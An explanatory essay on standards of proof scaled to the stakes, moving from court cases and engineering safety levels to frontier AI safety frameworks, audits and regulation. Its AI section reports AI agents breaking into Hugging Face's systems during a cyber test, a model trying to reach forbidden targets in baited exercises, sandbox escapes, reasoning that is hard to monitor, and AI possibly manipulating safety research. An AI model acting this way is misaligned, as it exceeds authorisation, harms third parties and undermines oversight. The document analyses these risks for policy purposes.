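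Forty years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard *Re H* (1996). A 15-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape, and the local authority then asked for care orders to protect her three younger sisters. The judge suspected that the girl was telling the truth but did not think it more likely than not, and the House of Lords agreed by three votes to two that he had to refuse the orders. Lord Nicholls reasoned that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, so the stronger the evidence for it should be.

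He meant this as a point about probability, but many lawyers took it as a higher standard of proof. According to Maclean and Hall, in *The standard of proof in children cases*, people working in child protection generally accepted from 1996 onwards that an "enhanced standard" applied to serious allegations. Nobody asked the House of Lords to reconsider *Re H* in a care case for over twelve years (Hayes, 2008, *Farewell to the Cogent Evidence Test*).

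The House of Lords ended the confusion in *In re B (Children)* (2008). Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported the next day that Baroness Hale had announced "loud and clear" that the standard was the balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or the consequences. Lord Hoffmann blamed the confusion on judges who had used similar words for different purposes. Some had wanted the criminal standard, or something like it, in a nominally civil case with grave consequences. Others had meant only that an improbable event takes more evidence to prove, and a few were confused.

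English law can therefore still raise the standard of proof when the stakes are very high, by applying the full criminal standard. The House of Lords did this in 2002 for anti-social behaviour orders, which were civil court orders restricting what a person could do.

### Rarity and gravity in Regent's Park

Hoffmann had earlier illustrated the point about improbable events with an animal seen in Regent's Park, a London park with a zoo. *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, recounts his argument that it takes better evidence to show that the animal was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian dog. In *Re B*, Hale replied that this depends on where the animal was. It is more likely to be a dog if it is on a lawn where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is beside the lions' enclosure and the door is open.

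A formula separates the two reasons for caution. Let *q* be the probability of a claim before the fact-finder hears a piece of evidence, and let *L* be how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim afterwards are *L* times *q*/(1 − *q*). The cost-ratio formula says to grant a claim only when those odds exceed *r*, so the evidence is strong enough if

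$$L > r \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

*q* reflects how rare the event is, and *r* reflects the harm of mistakes. Under the balance of probabilities, *r* stays at 1, but proving a rare event still requires a large *L*.

Suppose that one in a million large animals in the park outside the zoo is a lion. For an animal there to be probably a lion, *L* has to be about a million, meaning the evidence is a million times more likely if the animal is a lion than if it isn't. If *q* is 60% beside the open enclosure, *L* needs to be only about 0.67, so an animal there is probably a lion even if the evidence counts slightly against it. A lion is equally dangerous in both places, so the required evidence differs only because lions are rarer outside the zoo.

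When somebody has to act on a possible danger, higher stakes call for less proof. A walker who sees a 10% chance of a lion should leave at once, although the animal is probably a dog, because ignoring a lion is far worse than running from a dog. English family law accepts this reasoning for future harm. In *Re S-B (Children)*, a 2009 decision, the U.K. Supreme Court observed that a smaller likelihood of harm justifies immediate action when a child might be killed than when she might miss school. As with the imagined statute on a one-in-four chance of violence, the gravity of the harm changes the substantive rule but not the standard of proof.

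The same courts require a prediction of harm to be based on past facts proved on the balance of probabilities. In *Re B* the judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse had happened, and the House of Lords refused to let a "real possibility" of it count. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting in *Re H*, had compared the problem to that of wartime officials who receive five unconfirmed sightings of enemy bombers. If each sighting has a 20% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 67%. An official who ignored every sighting below 50% would sound no warning. The majority's rule stops a local authority from taking a child on suspicions alone, which is a good reason for it in many cases, but it also discards information about risk.

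The lion example is a poor guide to grave wrongs that are common. Hale's examples were alcohol and drug abuse, which can seriously harm a child but are not at all improbable. Suppose 40% of the parents in a group of care cases misuse drugs, and a relative's account is three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. The account raises the probability to 67%, and the accusation succeeds. If an equally reliable relative accuses a parent of deliberately poisoning a child, which one parent in a thousand has done, the probability reaches only 0.3%. Under ordinary reasoning, the poisoning already requires much more evidence. A judge who wants more evidence of the drug use than the relative's account has to argue that wrongly finding it is more than twice as bad as wrongly missing it.

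How improbable an allegation is also depends on what the court already knows. Few stepfathers abuse their stepdaughters, but when a stepdaughter has accused hers, the judge has to ask how often such accusations are false. Hale made a similar point about a baby with multiple fractures. Hardly anybody swings a baby against a wall, but if medical evidence shows that somebody did, the act is no longer improbable, and the only question is which of the people looking after the baby was responsible.

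Hale also rejected the argument from harmful mistakes, because the consequences in care cases are "serious either way" (quoted in Goetz 2009, *Let's Be Clear About "Clear and Convincing"*). Like Justice Rehnquist in *Santosky*, she was claiming that *r* is close to 1. That is reasonable for a care order, which a later judge can discharge. But an English court can also approve an adoption without the parents' consent on facts proved only on the balance of probabilities, a standard of proof that *Santosky* forbids for ending parental rights in the United States. English judges protect parents mainly by limiting when such adoptions are allowed. The U.K. Supreme Court held in 2013 that they are a last resort, for cases where nothing else will do.

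In *R (Maughan) v. HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020), the same court extended the single standard to inquests. James Maughan had died by hanging in a prison cell. Coroners had long told juries to find suicide only if it was proved beyond reasonable doubt. By three votes to two, the justices held that the balance of probabilities is enough for findings of suicide and unlawful killing. Lady Arden reasoned that a strict standard could leave suicides uncounted and make it harder to learn how to prevent them. The majority therefore considered the harm of wrongly failing to find suicide, which the older rule had neglected, but it did so when setting one standard for all inquests rather than in each case.

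### One standard in Canada

F.H. said that when he was about ten, a supervisor named Ian McDougall sexually assaulted him at a residential school for Indigenous children in British Columbia. He told nobody until 2000, when he told his wife. The trial judge believed him despite inconsistencies in his account, and found that McDougall had raped him four times during the 1968–69 school year. The provincial appeals court overturned her finding because she had not tested the evidence against a standard "commensurate with the allegation", a phrase that goes back to Denning in *Bater*. In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored the trial judge's finding. The court identified five approaches that Canadian judges had taken to such accusations and rejected them all in favour of one civil standard.

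Neyers's *Standard of Proof in Civil Litigation* (2008) reproduces long extracts from Justice Marshall Rothstein's reasons. Rothstein agreed with other writers that decision-makers can understand "more likely than not" but not a probability of 60% or 70%. This is doubtful, since Kagehiro and Stanton's mock jurors responded to numerical standards. Rothstein also thought it incongruous for a judge to conclude that something probably happened and then hold that it did not. But a judge can reject a claim because the proof is too weak, without holding that the claim is false, as criminal courts do when they acquit someone who is probably guilty.

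Rothstein's better argument was that society has less reason to favour the defendant in a civil suit than in a prosecution, because a plaintiff who wins damages does not send anyone to prison. York University's *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008) points out that an accusation of abusing children carries more stigma than those in other civil disputes. That makes a wrongful finding worse, but wrongly disbelieving someone who suffered such abuse is terrible as well. The argument works for suits between private parties, but it doesn't justify the ordinary standard when the state wants to confine a patient.

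Rothstein also rejected the idea that judges should look harder at the evidence in serious cases, because it implies that they may be careless in others. Every finding needs evidence "clear, convincing and cogent" enough to make it more likely than not. Canadian courts therefore use the American phrase for a middle standard to describe the evidence any plaintiff needs to win.

That left Goetz wondering whether the words "clear and convincing evidence" still meant anything in the Manitoba and Ontario statutes that required such evidence of police misconduct. In *Penner v. Niagara* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada treated Ontario's police standard as higher than the civil one, so a tribunal's finding that officers had not committed misconduct did not show that a civil suit against them would fail. *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008), from the blog that discussed the lioness, contrasts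 *McDougall* with a decision about a dentist by New Zealand's highest court the same year. The majority in that case kept a civil standard that judges apply flexibly according to the seriousness of the charge.

### Sports arbitration and the International Court of Justice

Rich's phrase "comfortable satisfaction" now sets the standard of proof in doping cases around the world. Arbitrators at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics used it, and the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook of international sport, later adopted it. Under the Code, an anti-doping organisation must prove a violation to the hearing panel's comfortable satisfaction, "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation". The proof required can vary with that seriousness, but it is always more than a balance of probabilities and less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dixon had denied that such a third standard existed, but the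 Code's drafters created one from his colleague's description of careful judgment.

In 2005 the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned the American sprinter Tim Montgomery for two years, although he had never failed a drug test. The arbitrators thought the charge so grave that it made no practical difference whether they applied the standard of comfortable satisfaction or the criminal standard. In most doping cases, though, a laboratory has found a banned substance in the athlete's sample, and its presence alone is a violation. The athlete then tries to reduce the punishment, for instance by proving on the balance of probabilities how the drug entered his body. Someone who unknowingly ate contaminated food may have no way to prove this, so the high standard for establishing a violation does little to protect him.

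The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has no written rule on the standard of proof. When Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide, the court said in its 2007 judgment that charges of exceptional gravity needed "fully conclusive" evidence. It applied the same standard to whether the killers' acts were legally Serbia's. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it asked for a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent the killings and to punish those responsible, but it did not find Serbia responsible for the killings themselves.

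The judges justified the high standard by the gravity of the charge, without comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly branding a country as genocidal is a great injustice, but so is wrongly denying to survivors that a state destroyed their community. The rarity of genocide is not a sufficient reason either, once the court has found that a genocide took place and only the responsible state is in doubt. Bosnia also lacked some of the evidence, because Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes and the court did not order it to produce the full text. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh criticised that choice in dissent. In 2023 six governments, intervening in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, urged the court not to set the bar for inferring genocidal intent so high that findings of genocide become nearly impossible.

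### Fixed tiers or a sliding standard

Under a sliding standard, litigants don't know how much proof they need until they read the judgment. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained at the International Court of Justice in 2003 that everyone agreed graver charges needed more convincing evidence, but that this gave the parties little guidance on how much would be enough. *Santosky* required states to set the standard in advance partly for this reason. The Canadian and English rule is even simpler than the American one because it avoids arguments about which tier a case belongs in, like the one lawyers had for decades over fraud.

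A sliding standard could in theory fit each case better. Suppose *r* is 2, so that the best threshold is about 67%, and a legislature has put cases of this type in a tier that requires 75%. A claim that is 70% likely to be true fails when it should succeed, but refusing it has an expected loss of 0.7, only slightly more than the 0.6 from granting it. If a judge instead sets the threshold and overestimates *r* as 4, he requires 80% and refuses a claim that is 78% likely to be true, for an expected loss of 0.78 instead of 0.44. The sliding standard does better only if judges can estimate the ratio for each case more accurately than a legislature can for the whole class.

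It also gives prejudice another way to affect the outcome, as it would have in *Santosky* if judges had chosen the standard for each family. But prejudice can still affect *q* under tiers and single standards. Rothstein let trial judges decide when an event is inherently improbable, a notion Code called mysterious in *The civil standard of proof confirmed*. A judge in the 1970s might have thought it wildly improbable that a member of a religious order would rape a child at a residential school. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission has since documented widespread abuse in those schools. Such a belief can also sustain itself, because if courts reject accusations of a wrong that seems rare, they record few findings of it, and it continues to seem rare.

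Discrimination law has a similar problem. In 2003 the Australian scholar Loretta de Plevitz argued that tribunals were using *Briginshaw* wrongly against people who complained of racial discrimination. Calling an employer racist is a serious charge, but that doesn't make discrimination rare, and its victims often have only indirect evidence. If judges have to say whether they want stronger evidence because the conduct is rare or because a mistake would do harm, the losing side can at least challenge that reason.

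A fixed tier gives appeals courts something definite to check, as McKusick argued about fraud in Maine. With a sliding standard, they first have to work out how sure the trial judge needed to be. In *Briginshaw*, Latham thought the trial judge had never decided the case on the right standard, while Dixon thought he had considered the matter properly and remained unpersuaded. In *McDougall*, the provincial appeal judges used the sliding standard to override the trial judge's view of a witness they had never seen. Goetz expected the single standard to make this harder, because how a judge weighs evidence is now more clearly a question of fact. That protects unsound findings as well as sound ones from second-guessing.

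The best argument for fixed tiers is that legislators or senior judges can compare the two errors openly, before they know who the parties are, and apply the same answer to everyone. Sliding standards are best defended on the ground that cases in the same category can have very different stakes. A disciplinary tribunal may hear one charge that would end a dentist's career if proved and another that would bring only a reprimand. Setting a separate standard for each penalty in advance would still largely match the standard to the stakes. Sliding standards make more sense for a body like the International Court of Justice, which hears few cases, no two of them much alike, and publishes long reasons for each.

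## Proof tied to the level of danger in engineering and in current AI frameworks

Engineers who build safety equipment also use fixed tiers. Before they build a part, they assign it a level based on how much harm its failure could do. A higher level requires a lower chance of failure, more evidence, or both. Since 2023, several AI developers have published similar policies that set stricter requirements for models that could do more damage.

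### Engineering assurance levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor when it overheats. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only in an emergency, level 1 allows at most one failure in 10 emergencies. Each further level divides that limit by ten, so level 4 allows at most one in 10,000.

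A safety requirement can limit how often a system may fail, and engineers can be more or less sure that the system meets that limit. About 300 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 emergencies. If the limit is one in 10,000, the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials, and 99% confidence takes about 46,000. In this example, the stricter limit adds far more testing than the stricter standard of proof.

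In IEC 61508, the recommended methods and the assessor's independence also depend on the level. The standard makes no recommendation about mathematical proofs of a software design at level 1 but highly recommends them at level 4. An independent person may assess a level 1 system, while level 4 calls for an independent organisation.

Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a guidance document with five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives the maker must meet, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement. Someone who did not do the original work must check some of these objectives.

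| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independently checked | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition changes the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each instruction runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Level B needs only two tests, one with the aircraft low and its wheels up, which sounds the warning, and one with the aircraft high and its wheels down, which does not. Level A needs at least three, because the tests must show that height and wheel position can each change the result on their own.

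DO-178C sets no failure rate for software at any level. Level A and level D programs must both do what their requirements specify, but the maker of a level A program must produce far more evidence that it does. This resembles Justice Pomeroy's reading of clear and convincing evidence in Maine, under which a fraud plaintiff needed better evidence to reach an ordinary conclusion.

An aircraft maker knows in advance that flight controls belong in a higher level than a reading lamp, but an AI developer usually has to train a model before finding out what it can do. Under AI frameworks, developers therefore assess whether a model has reached a capability level and, if it has, whether its safeguards are sufficient for that level.

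### Whether a model has reached a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High for a model that makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier and Critical for one that could open up a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

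Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. The staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and can ask for more research. OpenAI does not specify how sure the group must be.

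A model's classification can depend on how the group handles uncertainty. Suppose the group thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is Critical. The model stays at High if the group applies the higher level only when that level is more likely than not, but it counts as Critical if the group applies the higher level whenever it cannot rule it out. The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is below the higher level, and requires strong evidence for it.

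Taken literally, the phrase covers any possibility, however remote, so a developer who uses it must have an unstated probability threshold in mind. If missing a Critical model is nine times as bad as needlessly restricting a less dangerous one, the cost-ratio formula gives a threshold of 10%.

Anthropic adopted a similar burden in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). The assessment also relied on more subjective judgments than the company wanted. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had earlier promised to do for its more capable models. The evidence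 about safety therefore did not depend entirely on the uncertain finding that the model was below the threshold.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the automated-research threshold is now met "if we determine" either of two things. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, that research done by AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend points to further acceleration.

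Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold. The 2024 rule counted doubt against the model, but the new wording mostly leaves a model below the threshold when it is unclear whether the model has crossed it. However, the company needs only a plausible link between AI's work and the faster progress.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches one of these levels. This leaves some room for error, as "cannot rule out" does, but the company can set the margin before it sees the results.

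### Whether the safeguards are sufficient

At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if "it is confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

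"Confident" describes the standard of proof, and "sufficiently minimize" describes the risk threshold. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous capability level and so tells readers very little. The objection is fair, because OpenAI uses the same words for High and Critical, and nothing in them requires the group to be surer about a more dangerous model. The clearest change at Critical is that the requirement applies earlier. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be enough at that level, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

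The framework requires stronger evidence when OpenAI wants to lower its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The party that wants less protection must therefore meet a demanding standard, as a state must when it asks to end parental rights.

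Anthropic uses the phrase "strong argument" at every level, but the claim becomes much harder to prove as the level rises. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could help develop new weapons of this kind, the argument has to cover well-funded groups too. At the automated-research level, it has to cover the most capable states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

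Anthropic also calls for "very high evidentiary standards" when developers analyse threats from AI systems themselves, but only at the automated-research level. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the safety research and could have manipulated the results. This is a concern about reliability, like the chancellors' suspicion of invented stories about deeds. Anthropic can also require more evidence within a single level. It accepts a fairly simple argument against sabotage while the risk is "merely plausible", and expects a fuller one as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

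Anthropic's own experts present the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The company must also explain in the report whether the models' benefits justify their risks, which lets it consider the harm of wrongly holding a model back. If the case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they have no power under the policy to stop a release.

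The February rewrite also changed what happens if the argument fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the original policy promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now recommends strong arguments for the whole industry but does not promise to meet that standard alone. It reasons that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

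Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Both conditions set a standard of proof for claims about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain about them. For example, a 60% chance that no competitor is close is probably not clear evidence, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay, however weak its argument for safety. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the choice with the company.

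Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The case must show that the company has reduced the risks to "manageable levels", and a governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also reviews large-scale internal use. As in OpenAI's framework, the developer cannot release the model until the decision-maker is persuaded, but the decision-maker works for the developer.

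### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had several days of test results and the opinions of experts, and had not yet decided that Astra met either condition. It still paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

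On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced "cannot rule out" with "we now believe". Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have learned those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

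This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less clear that a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not explain how it counted them. But if OpenAI was wrong to call Astra Critical, the main result would be unnecessary restrictions.

The release documents show how the treatment of doubtful evidence can decide the first question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because three of four tests exceeded the scores set in advance. On one of them, a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% mark, and refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. That makes sense if the burden of proof is on the claim that a model is not dangerous, since a refusal does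 not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology because it passed none of the four current tests for that level. Astra fell well short on three of them, but on the fourth it scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. OpenAI called the pass marks preliminary and described all its capability tests as a "lower bound" on what a model might do. OpenAI may well be right about Astra's biological abilities, but failing four tests with provisional pass marks is weaker evidence for ruling out a level than OpenAI had demanded in cybersecurity on 7 August.

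On the second question, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It considered the danger that people would use Astra for attacks and the danger that Astra would act without permission. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI meant request-screening software and account monitoring to catch some of the rest. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, so it had to show only that this restricted release was safe enough, which is easier than showing that the model would be safe no matter who used it.

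To test for unauthorized action, OpenAI built baited exercises based on an incident earlier that summer, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the exercises, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It had also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

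All this shows that Astra was safer than Sol in several respects, but not how much risk OpenAI considered acceptable or how sure OpenAI was that the remaining risk was below that level. Astra was also better at cyberattacks, so it could do more harm in total even if it misbehaved less often.

The order of events also matters. The 2025 framework called for a halt if a model reached Critical, until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company defined stronger security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when Astra already existed. It stopped some training for two weeks, continued smaller experiments, and announced that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training.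 It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet the new requirements. If "cannot rule out" is enough to put a model in the higher level, one would expect a complete halt from 7 August until those requirements were ready. The partial pause may have been reasonable, but the company was setting the standard while judging a model against it. Justice Blackmun wanted courts to know the standard in advance partly to prevent this.

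### AI Assurance Levels

OpenAI and Anthropic each produce most of the evidence about their own models and then decide whether it is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the companies' claims. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an audit can establish.

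At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company. For example, if a developer claims to monitor everything its model does inside the company, an AAL-1 auditor might check the logs that the developer supplies, while an AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that no logs were missing or altered.

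Even an AAL-4 audit could find that a system is unsafe, or that nobody can tell whether it is safe. The level measures how independent and thorough the inquiry was, which is separate from the standard of proof. Courts also keep the two separate. Regulators could combine them, for instance by accepting a developer's own evidence for a weak model but requiring an outside audit for a stronger one.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for companies whose systems are within about a year of the most advanced, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Assurance would therefore rise with capability, although the level would depend on a company's position in the field rather than a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because an update can make a conclusion misleading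 within days.

Outside testing of Astra had limits that a higher level is meant to address. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily others could monitor the model's reasoning, but it had little time and could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent. In the system card, OpenAI reports that the institute therefore made no overall claim about whether monitoring would work. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a company could pass even if its safety arguments were poor.

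### What the law requires as proof

According to GovAI, the companies' policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

California's law, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify how strong the evidence must be, so a developer could comply by accurately publishing a weak argument. New York's law, which takes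 effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any large-scale risks to society. Under the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, a developer goes ahead with a model only if it judges these risks "acceptable". It explains why in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and generally has to involve independent evaluators. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the office's approval to release the model, but the Commission can object later, fine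 the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Act comes closer to requiring approval for certain uses. Before a company sells an AI system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, it will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company can usually do this check itself, but AI in some medical devices and other regulated products needs a certificate from an outside body. The level of scrutiny depends on what the system is for, so a simple program that reads medical scans may need a certificate when a far more capable general-purpose model does not.

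China requires something like approval before release. A company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities before launch. Under a national technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Much of the content the standard targets is political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful speech. The pass marks are the same for a small chatbot as for the country's most capable model.

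## Should the proof required for AI approval rise with capability?

Instead of applying the same pass marks to every model, as China does, a regulator could require stronger proof of safety from more capable models and refuse any whose developer could not supply it. The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. As models become more capable, wrongly approving one becomes worse relative to wrongly refusing one.
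2. The proof required should follow that ratio.
3. Regulators can measure capability before release, and it tracks what is at stake.
4. Developers can supply the proof.
5. Levels fixed in advance work better than judgment case by case.

Someone can accept that more dangerous models should require stronger proof and still doubt that anyone can measure the danger in time or produce that proof.

### Proposals for approval before release

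Supporters of approval rules usually point to medicines or aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for the United States, describes a drug disaster in 1937. A company sold a liquid version of a common strep throat medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962 it also required trials to test whether the drug works.

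The proposed scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation, and would have to forecast how the model's abilities would grow. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for the model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met each one. The regulator would then check the results and set the conditions for release. *Certified Safe* names five obstacles: a developer might use an unapproved model internally, nobody has a complete list of requirements, the experiments may be unreliable, computation is a crude way to identify dangerous models, and the process might slow American innovation.

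*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that the regulator set an acceptable limit for each kind of risk and that the developer show its activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. Developers could use evidence about what a model does, how it works internally and how they trained it, as well as about their own security and emergency planning.

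Critics doubt that such schemes would do more good than harm. The technologist Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that licensing AI models would probably be ineffective or backfire, and would concentrate power in a few hands. Older complaints about drug approval apply here too. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half.

If the required proof rises with capability, a small company with a weak model would have little to prove, which resolves part of Howard's objection. Peltzman's objection still stands, since the most capable models may also be the most useful.

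### Whether wrongful approval becomes relatively worse

The cost-ratio formula shows why usefulness matters. The numbers here are illustrative, and the first row describes a weak model.

| Harm from wrongful approval | Benefit lost by wrongful refusal | Cost ratio | Probability of safety required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |

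If greater capability multiplies the possible harm by 100 and leaves the benefit unchanged, the regulator should be 99% sure that the model is safe. If the benefit also grows tenfold, 91% is enough. If harm and benefit grow equally, just over 50% is enough, however powerful the model. The required proof should therefore rise with capability only if harm grows faster than benefit, and many abilities increase both. A model that finds flaws in software can help thieves break in and help engineers fix the flaws first.

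The best reply is that refusal usually delays a benefit, whereas approval can do permanent harm. If a safe model would produce 10 units of benefit a year and its developer returns with better evidence after six months, the mistaken refusal loses 5 units of benefit. But if a model helps start an epidemic, withdrawing approval will not end it. New York parents faced the same imbalance, because the state could file again if it lost, but parents who wrongly lost their rights could not. A regulator can also preserve some of the benefit by approving limited uses while it waits for more evidence.

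But delay can cause permanent harm if someone dies before a treatment arrives. Regulators may also overlook such deaths, because a disaster leads to public inquiries while nobody can identify the patients a refused model would have saved.

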